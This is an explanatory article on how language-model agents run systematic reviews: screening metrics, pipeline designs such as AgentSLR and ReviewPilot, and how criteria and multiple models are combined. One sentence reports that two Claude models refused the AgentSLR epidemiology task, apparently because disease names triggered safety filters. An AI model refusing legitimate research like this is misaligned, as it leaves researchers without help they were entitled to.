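# How language-model agents write systematic reviews: inclusion criteria, merging of study summaries and citations

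## What does a systematic review involve, and how is its accuracy measured?

A systematic review answers a question by finding every study that meets criteria fixed in advance and combining their findings. Most clinical guidelines rely on these reviews, and researchers in environmental and social science write them too. The work is slow because someone has to read thousands of abstracts to find the few dozen studies that meet the criteria. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models (programs that read and write text), at first for single steps such as sorting abstracts and more recently for whole reviews, from the search to a drafted manuscript. Judging how well these systems do requires knowing what each step demands and how well people perform it.

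### The stages of a review

After an antidepressant has lifted a major depression, many patients face the question of whether staying on the drug prevents a relapse. Kato, Hori and colleagues (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Discontinuation of antidepressants after remission with antidepressant medication in major depressive disorder*. Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) later used that review in *MetaSyn* to illustrate how they test language-model systems against 422 published reviews.

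A review starts with a protocol, a written plan that sets out the question, the search and the criteria. Many teams file it in PROSPERO, a public register at the University of York. Reviewers commit to the criteria before seeing the results because they could otherwise, without meaning to, choose criteria that favor the trials they like.

Reviewers usually frame the question using PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparison and outcome. In the antidepressant review, the population is people with major depressive disorder who got better on a drug, the intervention is continuing that drug, the comparison is switching to placebo, and the outcome is relapse. (Where nobody assigns a treatment, as with air pollution, exposure replaces intervention and the acronym becomes PECO.) Kato and colleagues also restricted study design, accepting only double-blind randomised trials, in which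 chance decides who gets the drug or placebo and neither patient nor doctor knows which was given. Each trial had to run for at least 12 weeks after random assignment. They excluded studies of bipolar disorder, seasonal depression and several other conditions.

Criteria like these are much narrower than a topic. A search for antidepressants and relapse may well find a trial that moved recovered patients to a different antidepressant from the one that had worked for them, but it fails the criteria. Xie and colleagues point out that two articles can have similar topics and still need opposite decisions because one has the wrong comparator or follow-up period.

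Reviewers next search databases for studies. Kato and colleagues searched MEDLINE, Embase and Cochrane CENTRAL and got 14,871 records. A record is one search result, usually a title and abstract. Removing duplicates left 13,595. Reviewers then screen the records in two rounds. They first judge titles and abstracts, which in this case excluded 13,274 records, and then read the full text of the rest. Of the 321 full texts, 281 did not meet the criteria, leaving 40 trials with 8,890 participants.

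Two people normally screen studies independently, so that each can catch what the other misses. Cochrane, the international network whose handbook sets the standard for health reviews, allows a single screener for titles and abstracts if a team cannot manage two, but considers two essential for the final decision on full texts, according to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (2025).

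The number 40 refers to trials, not articles. A single study can produce several articles. ANTLER, a British trial, randomly assigned 478 patients to stay on their antidepressants or taper off to placebo. Its main aim was to compare relapse, but *Do antidepressants change our interpretations of facial emotions?* (2026) uses data from the same patients for a different question. A reviewer who treated each ANTLER article as a separate study would count those patients more than once, so someone has to group articles by study first.

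Extraction means copying defined items from each paper into a form: how many patients were in each arm, how many relapsed, and which drug and dose they took. Reviewers often have to decide how to handle differences between trials. Some of the antidepressant trials defined relapse as a score of 22 or more on a standard depression scale, while others left it to clinical judgement. One trial followed patients for 100 weeks when the average was about 40, and Kato and colleagues used its relapse rate at 48 weeks instead of the final one.

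Reviewers also assess each study's risk of bias, the likelihood that flaws in its design or conduct distort its result. Dropout is a common concern because nobody can be sure how all the patients who left would have fared. In the 32 trials that Kato and colleagues could combine to measure dropout, 43% of patients on the drug and 58% of those on placebo left early for any reason.

Reviewers then write the synthesis, a combined account of what the included studies show. If the studies measured similar things, reviewers can run a meta-analysis, which in effect takes a weighted average of their results. Kato and colleagues found that 20.9% of patients who stayed on the drug relapsed, against 39.7% of those who switched to placebo. The pooled odds ratio was 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.43. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it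 doesn't, so staying on the drug cut the odds of relapse by a little over 60%. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of 0.40, which differs slightly from the pooled figure because the meta-analysis compares patients within each trial before averaging. About one relapse is avoided for every six people who stay on the drug.

When studies are too few or too different for their results to be averaged, reviewers write a narrative synthesis, which describes and weighs the studies in words. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) did this in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, with six studies that measured reviewers' mistakes in different ways.

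The last stage is the report, and the standard for it is PRISMA 2020, a checklist of 27 items with a flow diagram that shows how many records entered and left at each step. Kato and colleagues published their counts as a PRISMA diagram. PRISMA governs only reporting, so a review could satisfy every item and still have missed half the evidence. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language-model system that drafts whole reviews, notes that only reports, not tools, can comply with PRISMA.

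### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, one word fragment at a time. Given an abstract and a list of criteria, it can produce a verdict and a reason the same way it produces any other text.

A model's context window is the most text it can process at once, including its instructions and its own output. The 321 full texts in the antidepressant review would total about 1.6 million words at roughly 5,000 words each, which is one reason systems tend to handle papers one at a time or in batches.

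Retrieval picks documents out of a large collection, usually by how closely their wording or meaning matches a query, and places them in the model's context window. This finds papers on a topic, but their eligibility for the review still has to be decided.

An agent is a language model that takes several steps and uses tools, such as a database search or code, to finish a task. Cruz and colleagues use the AI company Anthropic's distinction between agents, which direct their own process, and workflows, in which models follow steps set by a programmer. Some systems combine the two. PARIS, for example, runs its steps in a fixed order, but an agent carries out each step.

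### What a review costs, and how often people get it wrong

Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, examined 195 completed reviews from PROSPERO and found a mean of 67.3 weeks from the registered start to publication, with an average of five people per review. These weeks are elapsed time rather than working time, since most reviewers have other duties. For working time, Borah and colleagues cite an older study of 37 reviews, in which specialists at a private company spent a median of 1,110 hours per review. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* (2025) found that teams reviewing animal studies planned on a median of 6.8 months but needed 11.5 to reach submission.

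Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, cite estimates of 0.9 minutes per abstract, 7 minutes per full text and 53 minutes per extraction, for each reviewer. At those rates, two people doing every step of the antidepressant review would spend about 408 hours on abstracts, 75 on full texts and 71 on extraction. Nearly three quarters of their time would go to screening abstracts, even though they exclude almost all of the records. This is not unusual. In half of the reviews that Borah and colleagues examined, fewer than 1% of the records were included in the end.

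Estimates of a systematic review's cost depend on which work is counted. Cruz and colleagues quote about $141,000 in staff costs for a single review, a figure calculated from a formula rather than taken from accounts. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* (2026) puts the human cost at about $2,000, but this covers only screening, appraisal and extraction for about 33 articles, at the minimum wage. Those steps took people about 116 hours when done in duplicate, and took a language model about 10 hours.

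People also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked 278,934 decisions on abstracts, from 25 reviews at one American centre, and found that 10.76% disagreed with the final list of included studies. Most of these errors were probably harmless, because the reviewer had kept an abstract that later turned out to be ineligible, as a cautious screener would be expected to do. Wrong rejections can make up at most about 2.7 of the 10.76 percentage points, since only 5.48% of records reached the final list and at least one of the two reviewers must have kept each of those. The data don't include the more serious error, in which both reviewers reject an eligible study, because that study never reaches the final list.

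Lone screeners look considerably worse when measured by how many eligible studies they find. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* (2021) draws on three earlier studies, whose screeners ranged from experienced reviewers to students. Individuals found between 47% and 90% of the eligible studies, while pairs found an estimated 99% to 100%. In a more recent comparison that Cruz and colleagues cite, human reviewers found 81.7%.

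Extraction goes wrong at least as often. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) checked data from 10,386 trials in 201 reviews of side effects against the original sources, and could not reproduce the reviewers' numbers for 17.0% of the trials. About 85% of the reviews contained at least one such error, although most reported using two people to extract the data. One meta-analysis gave 482 patients with heart failure for a trial that had reported 68. The 482 were patients who had stopped treatment because of toxicity. For about 30% of the errors, Xu and colleagues could not trace where the number came from, so some of those numbers may have been right.

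Reported error rates for data extraction vary widely. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) gives a rate of around 15% of items and links it to the review by Mathes and colleagues. In that review, one study had error rates from 8% to 42%, depending on the outcome and the systematic review examined, and another found errors in half of all the systematic reviews.

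These errors seldom change a review's result. Xu and colleagues recalculated 288 meta-analyses with corrected numbers; 10 reversed direction and 19 gained or lost statistical significance. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), experts repeated parts of ten reviews. Of 46 extracted results, 19 differed from the originals for reasons other than software, but only one pooled result changed in direction or significance, and that difference disappeared once the experts had the full eligibility criteria. Ten reviews is a small sample. The experts also worked from full texts that the original teams had already found, so the exercise could not show how missing a study during abstract screening would affect the result.

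### Measuring the accuracy of screening

Suppose a search returns 2,000 records, of which 40 are eligible, and a system sorts them as follows.

| | Eligible (40) | Not eligible (1,960) |
|---|---|---|
| System keeps | 38 | 98 |
| System rejects | 2 | 1,862 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of eligible records that the system keeps. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that it rejects. Precision is the share of kept records that are eligible. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity). Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The next table gives these measures for the system above, for a rule that rejects every record, and for a strict system that keeps only 20 of the eligible records, plus 5 ineligible ones.

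| Measure | Calculation for the first system | First system | Reject everything | Strict system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 38 ÷ 40 | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Specificity | 1,862 ÷ 1,960 | 95% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Precision | 38 ÷ 136 | 28% | undefined | 80% |
| F1 | 76 ÷ 176 | 43% | 0% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 1,900 ÷ 2,000 | 95% | 98% | 98.8% |

The rule that rejects every record finds no relevant studies, yet its accuracy is higher than the first system's because 98% of the records should be rejected. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for screening. F1 gives this rule a low score, but it ranks the strict system, which misses half the relevant studies, above the one that misses a twentieth.

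A precision figure means little unless the reader knows what share of the records were eligible. Precision here is only 28%, despite two scores of 95%, because ineligible records outnumber eligible ones by 49 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among them produces 98 wrong inclusions. If 40 of the 13,595 records in the antidepressant search were eligible, the same system would wrongly keep about 678, and precision would fall to about 5%. Precision is higher when most records are eligible. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* (2025) tested a screening system called ISLaR on 160 abstracts, of which human reviewers had kept 119. ISLaR rejected only 59% of the ineligible ones but still reached a precision of 86%.

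All of these measures are also affected by errors in the reference standard, the set of answers (usually human decisions) against which a system is scored. If the reviewers missed an eligible study and the system finds it, that counts as a false positive. Of ISLaR's 29 errors on abstracts, 6 were on abstracts that the human reviewers had disagreed about.

Missing a relevant study can do more harm than including an irrelevant one. At 7 minutes each, the 98 wrong inclusions in the example take one person about eleven and a half hours to read, and that person can remove them during full-text screening. Nobody goes looking for the 2 missed studies. Losing 2 trials out of 40 might barely change an average, and random losses would be tolerable. But if the missed studies have something in common, such as an unusual way of describing relapse or a disappointing result played down in the abstract,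 losing them biases the synthesis in one direction, and the reviewers cannot detect this from the studies they kept. Sensitivity is therefore the most important measure, well ahead of the amount of reading left for people.

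## How is a reviewing agent built?

Developers of a reviewing agent have to decide how much work to give the model in each call and what to save between calls. They mostly use one of three designs: a single call that does everything, a loop in which the model chooses its own searches, or a fixed pipeline of separate stages. The design affects accuracy and largely determines what a person can check afterwards.

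### One call, a search loop or a pipeline

One-pass generation starts from a fixed pool of papers from an earlier search. A program puts all of them into the model's context window, along with the question and the criteria, and asks for the whole report in a single call. Even the 40 trials in the antidepressant review would come to about 200,000 words, so someone usually has to narrow the pool first. The model has no memory beyond the context window. Because it outputs only the report, a reader cannot tell whether it judged a missing trial ineligible or overlooked it.

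In a deep-research loop, the model writes a query, reads the results, and decides what to search for next or whether to stop. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all offer tools that work this way. The agent's memory is a log of queries, pages and notes, which the program may have to shorten to fit the context window. This method suits someone exploring a topic, but each search depends on the results of the last, whereas a systematic review's protocol fixes the search in advance. The tools link to their sources, but *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that they do not show which papers they excluded and why, or where each extracted value came from.

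In a fixed pipeline, each stage of the review has its own model call or agent, and a programmer sets the order of the stages. The stages pass results through saved files, such as a list of records with a verdict on each. The input to the call that extracts data from a trial never includes the thousands of rejected abstracts. Anyone can look up a particular record in the files and find the stage at which it was removed.

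| Design | Keeps in memory | Passes on | Open to inspection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass generation | All the papers, in one context window | Only the finished report | The report and its citations |
| Deep-research loop | A log of searches, pages and notes | Results and notes, from one search to the next | The report, its citations and sometimes the search log |
| Fixed pipeline | Saved files, of which each call sees a small part | Records, verdicts and extracted values | Every saved decision |

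Sami, Rasheed and colleagues had already set out to automate the whole review process in *System for systematic literature review using multiple AI agents* (2024). Rouzrokh, in *Latterview*, describes LatteReview, an early modular framework whose agents users can arrange as they like. Rouzrokh tested an arrangement in which two cheap "junior" models screened titles and abstracts and a stronger "senior" model settled their disagreements. Performance was measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a system ranks a random eligible record above a random ineligible one. Guessing would score 0.5. The system scored between 0.71 and 0.95 on six public datasets. On another dataset, its score fell from 0.94 with the simplest criteria to 0.79 with the most complex. Tuning the prompts and cut-off on 150 records per task brought accuracy to 99% on new records, although accuracy is a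 weak measure when few records are eligible. Screening 1,000 abstracts took about a minute and cost about $1.20.

Later pipelines, including PARIS by Cruz and colleagues, cover more of the review. Cruz and colleagues also describe LUMEN, in which 11 agents work through six phases of a review with meta-analysis at a median cost of $22.65. Another pipeline, otto-SR, is for Cochrane-style reviews of treatments.

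### AgentSLR, stage by stage

Padarha, Kearns and colleagues released *AgentSLR* in March 2026, and a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper. The system imitates the work of the Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group (PERG) at Imperial College London, which reviews research on viruses that the World Health Organization considers priorities for epidemic planning. PERG collects parameter estimates (such as the share of cases that die), mathematical models of transmission, and records of past outbreaks.

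The program retrieves articles by sending a version of PERG's search terms to PubMed, Europe PMC and OpenAlex. It merges duplicates, tries up to four open-access sources for each PDF, and discards records that have no abstract. The team's test covers only about 27% of the articles in PERG's collection because the rest were not available this way. The team separately tested 1,004 paywalled articles and got broadly similar scores, so the open articles were probably not easier. But a real review that relied on open access alone would lack most of the evidence.

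**Abstract screening.** The model screens each record in a separate call, which includes the review's aims and 11 criteria. It works through the criteria one by one, then gives a verdict. Its instructions are to include the record if it is unsure.

**Conversion.** A text-recognition model turns each PDF into plain text with simple formatting.

In full-text screening, the model applies similar criteria to the whole article, which must also contain models or estimates that can go into the dataset.

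**Extraction.** For each class of parameter, one call reads the article and pulls out the relevant passages. Later calls receive only these passages, which saves money and keeps the model on its task. One call fills in the value, another fills in the population, and a last one merges the estimates if a paper splits them into three or more subgroups. Every answer has to fit a schema, a form that fixes the type of each field and often the allowed values. If an answer breaks the schema, the program rejects it and the model tries again. None of the language models' final entries for transmission models broke the schema, whereas 4% to 23% of PERG's own entries did, depending on the virus. A schema cannot catch a wrong number of the right type. The system looks for supporting quotations after the model has settled on a value, so it may find a plausible quotation for a mistake.

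Ordinary code counts the records, draws the tables and figures, and assembles a first draft of the report. A model rewrites the draft as a narrative, using only that material. A second model call scores the result from 1 to 5 on eight points, such as whether the data support each claim, and lists what to fix. A third call makes the revisions. If the model drops a table or figure, the code adds it back at the end. The team did not score these reports. It found that summaries written without such constraints tended to over-interpret the data.

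### How well AgentSLR works

The team generated reviews for nine pathogens, but PERG had not finished its own work on all of them. The screening scores therefore cover seven pathogens, the scores for parameters and transmission models cover four, and the scores for outbreaks cover two. The table shows F1 and the estimated cost per pathogen for each of the five models the team compared.

| Stage | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi-K2.5 | GLM-4.7 |
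|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract screening | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Full-text screening | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Parameters | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Transmission models | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Outbreaks | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Cost per pathogen | $14 | $1,348 | $74 | $277 | $811 |

No model was best at everything, and price did not reliably predict performance. GPT-5.2 cost about 97 times as much as gpt-oss-120b and scored slightly lower on average. Newer models have since outperformed all five. The team also tried two Claude models, but they refused the task, apparently because the names of dangerous diseases triggered their safety filters.

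The screening rows report macro F1, the average of the F1 for eligible records and the F1 for ineligible ones. This average can hide a large loss of eligible studies. On abstracts about Marburg virus, GPT-5.2 had a precision of 0.97, a recall of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.62. These numbers are consistent only if all three are averages over both classes, which would mean the model kept only about one eligible record in six.

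Six epidemiologists compared samples of gpt-oss-120b's extractions with the articles. When the system flagged a paper as containing a parameter, they agreed 66% of the time, compared with 61% for outbreaks and 40% for transmission models. The individual fields were more accurate, with 77% to 83% correct. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means usable with moderate supervision, the experts rated the extractions 4.2 for parameters, 3.9 for outbreaks and 2.8 for transmission models.

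The experts found that the system sometimes mistook results that a paper merely cited for new findings. It also confused the attack rate, the share of a population infected during an outbreak, with the share who carry antibodies. It correctly identified the group of people studied only 49% of the time. The experts judged 81% of the parameter values correct, while the automatic scoring had given that field an F1 of 0.14 to 0.23. At least part of this gap is probably because the automatic scoring requires an exact match, so it penalises the same number written in a different format.

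The abstract of *AgentSLR* describes the system's performance as comparable to that of human researchers. The expert ratings do not support this for extraction, and the team now considers the models it tested not yet reliable enough to work unsupervised.

The abstract also reports that review time fell from about seven weeks to 20 hours, a 58-fold speed-up. An average pathogen had 9,132 abstracts, 1,102 full texts and 395 papers for extraction. A PERG researcher estimated that each abstract would take a person 45 seconds, each full text 4 minutes and each extraction 30 minutes, or 385 hours in total. The team converted this into 48 eight-hour days and compared it with a machine that runs around the clock. In hours worked, 385 against 20, the system was about 19 times faster. This figure is still rough because it counts one person per article, although PERG uses two for screening, and so understates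 the human time. It also leaves out the time people would need to check the system's output.

### ReviewPilot

AgentSLR's developers wrote its criteria and schemas in advance for one kind of review. ReviewPilot, from October 2026, is also a pipeline, but researchers set the criteria and schema by chatting with the system. A lead agent coordinates four others, which handle search, prompt writing, screening and extraction. If a researcher asks in the chat for a new field or a narrower criterion, the system changes a draft, and the change takes effect only when the researcher confirms it outside the chat. The prompt-writing agent then reads up to 200 records and writes guidance on borderline cases. The researcher can edit this guidance.

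A project memory stores the conversation, the confirmed versions of the criteria and schema, the state of each stage, and every correction with the researcher's reason for it. Saved settings override old chat messages, so the agent should not act on a request the researcher has dropped. When someone changes a criterion after screening, the system marks everything that depended on it as outdated until a rerun.

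Each screening decision comes with a one-sentence reason that states the deciding rule, and one of five labels from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". Only the two lowest labels lead to rejection. For each extracted value, the model supplies a quotation and a page number, and ordinary code searches the PDF for the quotation. If the code finds it, the system labels the value "verified". Xue and colleagues stress that this shows only that the words are in the paper, not that they support the value.

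Xue and colleagues compared ReviewPilot with AgentSLR and with a single prompt that handles each record or paper in one call, without the extra guidance and checks. They tested screening on 5,614 records from four of PERG's reviews, 854 of which PERG's reviewers had kept based on title and abstract, and extraction on 178 papers. ReviewPilot had the highest F1 with all three models they tried. Its best scores were 0.776 for screening (with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and 0.788 for extraction (with gpt-6-luna). These are the results with DeepSeek:

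| | Single prompt | AgentSLR | ReviewPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, macro F1 | 0.632 | 0.717 | 0.776 |
| Eligible records kept, of 854 | about 812 | about 781 | about 745 |
| Records sent to full-text reading | about 2,504 | about 1,875 | about 1,460 |
| Extraction, F1 | 0.767 | 0.735 | 0.782 |
| Values correct, with a quotation found in the paper | 56% | 44% | 70% |

The second row is not in the paper but can be calculated from the macro recall and the share of records that each system kept. It reverses the ranking. ReviewPilot scored best because it rejected more ineligible records, but it also lost more eligible ones than AgentSLR or the single prompt. With the other two models, ReviewPilot again kept the smallest share of eligible records (87% to 91%, compared with 90% to 96% for AgentSLR and 91% to 97% for the single prompt). With DeepSeek, choosing ReviewPilot over AgentSLR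 would save about 415 full-text readings, or 48 hours at 7 minutes each, and lose about 36 more records that PERG's reviewers had kept. Few review teams would accept that loss to save the time, even though some of those records would have failed at full text anyway.

ReviewPilot's lead may also be smaller on new material, because Xue and colleagues refined its screening procedure and prompt-writing instructions using scores on these same PERG records. They ran each method once per model and lowered AgentSLR's reasoning setting in some runs. ReviewPilot's advantage in traceable values is more convincing, because it was large with every model.

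They also ran two complete reviews of research on language models, one in biomedicine and one in human-computer interaction. The system could not obtain PDFs for 336 of the 1,705 records that passed screening in the biomedicine review, and for 153 of 980 in the other. Unless researchers add the missing PDFs by hand, a review could lose more papers because of them than through wrong decisions by the model.

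### What separate stages gain and lose

The clearest gain is that people can find and fix mistakes. In the review of human-computer interaction, the researcher reinstated three papers that the system had excluded, which would hardly have been possible without a list of exclusions and reasons. Developers can also test each stage separately and choose a different model for each, which seems worthwhile given the AgentSLR scores.

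Splitting the work into steps does not by itself make the answers more accurate. In the ReviewPilot comparison, a single prompt beat AgentSLR's many-step extraction on F1 with all three models, for less than 40% of the cost. This may be partly because AgentSLR screens papers again before extracting from them, and any paper it wrongly rejects counts as an empty extraction.

Information can be lost at each handover between stages. If three stages each kept 95% of the eligible studies, and their errors were independent, about 34 of the 40 antidepressant trials would remain. AgentSLR shows a similar loss when extracting parameters from a single paper. With gpt-oss-120b, the first call identified 92% of the cases in which a paper contained a given class of parameter, but the full pipeline extracted only about 47% of the individual entries that PERG had recorded.

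AgentSLR also tested skipping the abstract stage and sending every article straight to full-text screening. Macro recall, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 0.81 to 0.89, so the abstract stage had been discarding eligible studies that the model would have recognised from the full text. But precision fell, screening took 9.6 hours instead of 4.2, and the cost of converting PDFs rose from $37 to $303. Macro recall was highest, at 0.92, when people screened the abstracts and the model screened the full texts. However, that comparison favours the human screeners, because their decisions were the reference standard and none of their rejections could count as a mistake.

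## How does an agent apply inclusion and exclusion criteria?

A protocol states its criteria in prose, sometimes in one long sentence. To apply them, an agent has to separate the conditions, check each one against the text of a record, and combine the answers into a decision to keep or reject the record. Some systems do all of this in one model call, while others ask the model about each criterion separately and combine the answers in ordinary code.

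### From prose to a decision

Slightly simplified, the criteria of the antidepressant review become seven questions. A study qualifies if the answer is yes to six of them and no to the other. Suppose the search finds this imaginary abstract: "Patients whose major depression had remitted on sertraline were randomly assigned to continue sertraline or take placebo. Relapse was less frequent with sertraline." An agent could answer the questions as follows.

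| Question | Answer | Basis in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Had the participants recovered from major depression on an antidepressant? | Yes | Remission on sertraline |
| Did one group stay on the same drug? | Yes | Continued sertraline |
| Did the other group switch to placebo? | Yes | Placebo group |
| Was the trial both randomised and double-blind? | Unclear | Random assignment, but no mention of blinding |
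| Did it last at least 12 weeks after random assignment? | Unclear | No length given |
| Did it measure relapse? | Yes | Relapse compared |
| Exclusion: did it enrol people with bipolar or seasonal depression? | Unclear | No mention |

The usual rule is to keep a record only if it meets every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion, as in, for example, *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026). One clear failure is therefore enough to reject a record. This record has no clear failure but three unclear answers, so the decision depends on how the reviewers want to treat unclear answers.

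Under "unclear means keep", the record goes on to full-text screening, where someone spends about 7 minutes reading it and the trial's methods section will probably settle both the blinding and the length. "Unclear means reject" would exclude the trial even though nothing in the abstract conflicts with the criteria. Rejecting makes more sense at full text, because there is no later stage for finding the answer.

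Reviewers can set a different rule for each criterion when an abstract doesn't show whether a study meets it. Abstracts rarely list the patients a trial did not enrol, so rejecting every record without a statement about bipolar disorder would leave almost no trials. In *CARF*, Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026) needed a stricter rule for a review of how researchers establish causes of death. Many abstracts mention deaths only in passing, so their prompt told the model to reject a study if it was unclear whether the study identified what people had died of.

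Models sometimes make mistakes when combining their answers on separate criteria. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, examined disagreements between models and researchers in six software-engineering reviews. In a review about time pressure, a paper had to meet only one of two inclusion criteria, but the models occasionally rejected papers that met only one. The team re-ran the screening, asking about each criterion separately and combining the answers in code, and found that the models had wrongly rejected four eligible papers this way. In the same review, one model often gave the right reason but the wrong verdict, probably because an exclusion criterion contained the word "not".

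### Scores with a cut-off

A developer can ask the model for a number, such as the probability that a record is eligible, instead of yes, no or unclear, and keep every record that scores above a cut-off. Reviewers can then lower the cut-off to lose fewer studies, without running the model again. But the model generates the number as text, and it may not match how often the model is right. Mäntylä and colleagues noticed that models rarely answer 0.5 but fairly often answer 0.3 or 0.7. When scores bunch like this, moving the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 may change almost nothing, while moving it past 0.7 removes many records at once. To choose a cut-off, reviewers need a sample of records whose eligibility is already known.

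A single score also doesn't show which criterion lowered it. Asking for a probability per criterion avoids this, but someone still has to choose how to combine the probabilities. A record that scores 0.8 on each of six criteria passes if the rule requires at least 0.5 on every criterion. If the code multiplies the scores instead, the result is about 0.26, and the record fails because it is below the same 0.5 cutoff.

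A model's confidence in a decision is easy to confuse with the record's relevance, but a model can be very confident that a record is irrelevant. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review*, had a cheap model rate its confidence in each decision and sent records rated below 0.9 to a stronger model. About 13% of 9,515 records went to the second model, for roughly $4, and the average F1 rose from 0.552 to 0.563. The gain is small, and the method cannot recover an eligible study that the cheap model rejected with high confidence.

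### Why small errors add up

Suppose an agent includes a study only if it answers yes to all six required questions, and for eligible studies it answers each one correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent will include an eligible study with probability 0.97⁶, or 83%, so it would wrongly exclude about seven of 40 eligible trials. To keep 95% of them, it would have to answer each question correctly 99.1% of the time.

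Errors probably cluster in practice, since a vague abstract makes several questions hard at once. In the best case, all the errors fall on the same studies and the agent keeps 97% of eligible studies. In the worst case, no study has more than one error and the agent keeps 82%, which is close to the result when errors are independent.

The same rule excludes nearly all ineligible studies. A study that fails only one criterion is included only if the agent misjudges that criterion and answers the other five correctly, which happens 2.6% of the time (0.03 × 0.97⁵). Requiring every criterion therefore raises specificity but lowers sensitivity, which matters more in screening. Keeping studies when an answer is "unclear" restores some sensitivity. If two thirds of the agent's errors on eligible studies were "unclear" instead of "no", only 1% of its answers about these studies would lead to exclusion,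 and 94% of the studies would be kept.

Ye, Meresh and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model (LLM)-based agentic artificial intelligence tool streamlines research processes*, took splitting much further. For a review of blood markers in heart failure, they broke the criteria into 136 tasks, each with its own agent. A search step found the full-text passages each agent needed, and another agent checked unusual answers. At 97% accuracy per answer, a rule that required all 136 answers to be right would keep fewer than 2% of eligible papers, so the system must combine its answers more leniently. Its sensitivity was 78% and then 81% on two training batches. The team then changed the settings to reduce misses. On 97 new papers, sensitivity was 91% but specificity was only 53%, so nearly half of the ineligible papers got through. The study didn't compare the system with a single prompt, so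 it doesn't show whether the splitting helped.

In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) came closer to a direct test. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 1,726 records from 24 reviews. In one run, the models judged each criterion and gave an overall verdict. In the other, they judged only the criteria, and code combined those judgments using each review's rule, for example (IC1 AND IC2 AND IC3) AND NOT (EC1 OR EC2), where IC and EC stand for inclusion and exclusion criteria. Recall was one to five percentage points lower with the code for seven models and one point higher for the eighth. On average, the run with code missed ten more of the roughly 360 eligible papers.

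Huotala and colleagues suggest that a model giving its own verdict can weigh the criteria against each other, whereas code rejects a paper for a single wrong answer. They changed the instructions and the answer format at the same time, so the rejection rule may not explain the whole difference. The models also had to answer yes or no for each criterion, and allowing "unclear" might have prevented some of the losses. Splitting the criteria still lets a person see which answer removed a paper and correct the rule without running the models again.

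### Adding a second or third model

Adding a second screener reduces misses if a study goes forward whenever either screener keeps it. If each misses 10% of eligible studies and their errors are independent, both miss the same study only 1% of the time. This rule also means more reading, because any ineligible study that either screener keeps goes forward too.

Language models learn from much of the same text, so two models may well make the same mistake when reading an unhelpful abstract. Suppose each model misses 10% of eligible studies. If their misses are independent, both models miss 1% of eligible studies. If 5% of eligible studies have abstracts that mislead every model, and only the other misses are independent, both models miss 5.3%.

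Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, accepted a decision only if three models from different developers agreed, and left the other records to people. In their own review, the models agreed on 402 of the 471 records that people had already screened, and rejected only one relevant record among those 402. The rule did less well on four older datasets. In one, the models agreed on 106 of 173 records but rejected 15% of the eligible records among those 106. If each model had independently missed 20% of eligible studies, all three would have missed the same study less than 1% of the time.

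Hilkenmeier and colleagues report that full agreement among models scores higher than a majority vote on every measure. However, they scored the majority vote on all records and full agreement only on those where the models agreed, which are presumably easier. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which rule loses fewer studies on the same records.

Debate between models does not correct the errors they share either. In *Automating Literature Screening with Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking*, Wang, Chen and colleagues had two models screen 2,107 records from five education reviews. When the models disagreed, each saw the other's reasons and reconsidered, for up to three rounds. Recall rose from 0.42 for either model alone to 0.49, and 92 records remained unresolved. A debate starts only after a disagreement, so it cannot recover a study that both models rejected. For the same reason, keeping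 every record that either model initially accepted would have found at least as many eligible studies as the debate did, though also more ineligible ones.

### What to put in the prompt

Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, tested 22 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on a review of how researchers automate literature reviews. They used three prompts. With the first, the models only had to decide whether a paper uses AI to automate any part of a review. The second added inclusion criteria, with a list of the steps that count, such as searching and screening. The third also added exclusions, such as ordinary reviews about AI in a particular field. Zabaleta and Lin measured F2, which is 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall) and gives recall more weight than precision. Inclusion criteria raised the average F2 by 17.0%, and adding the exclusions brought the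 total gain to 28.8%.

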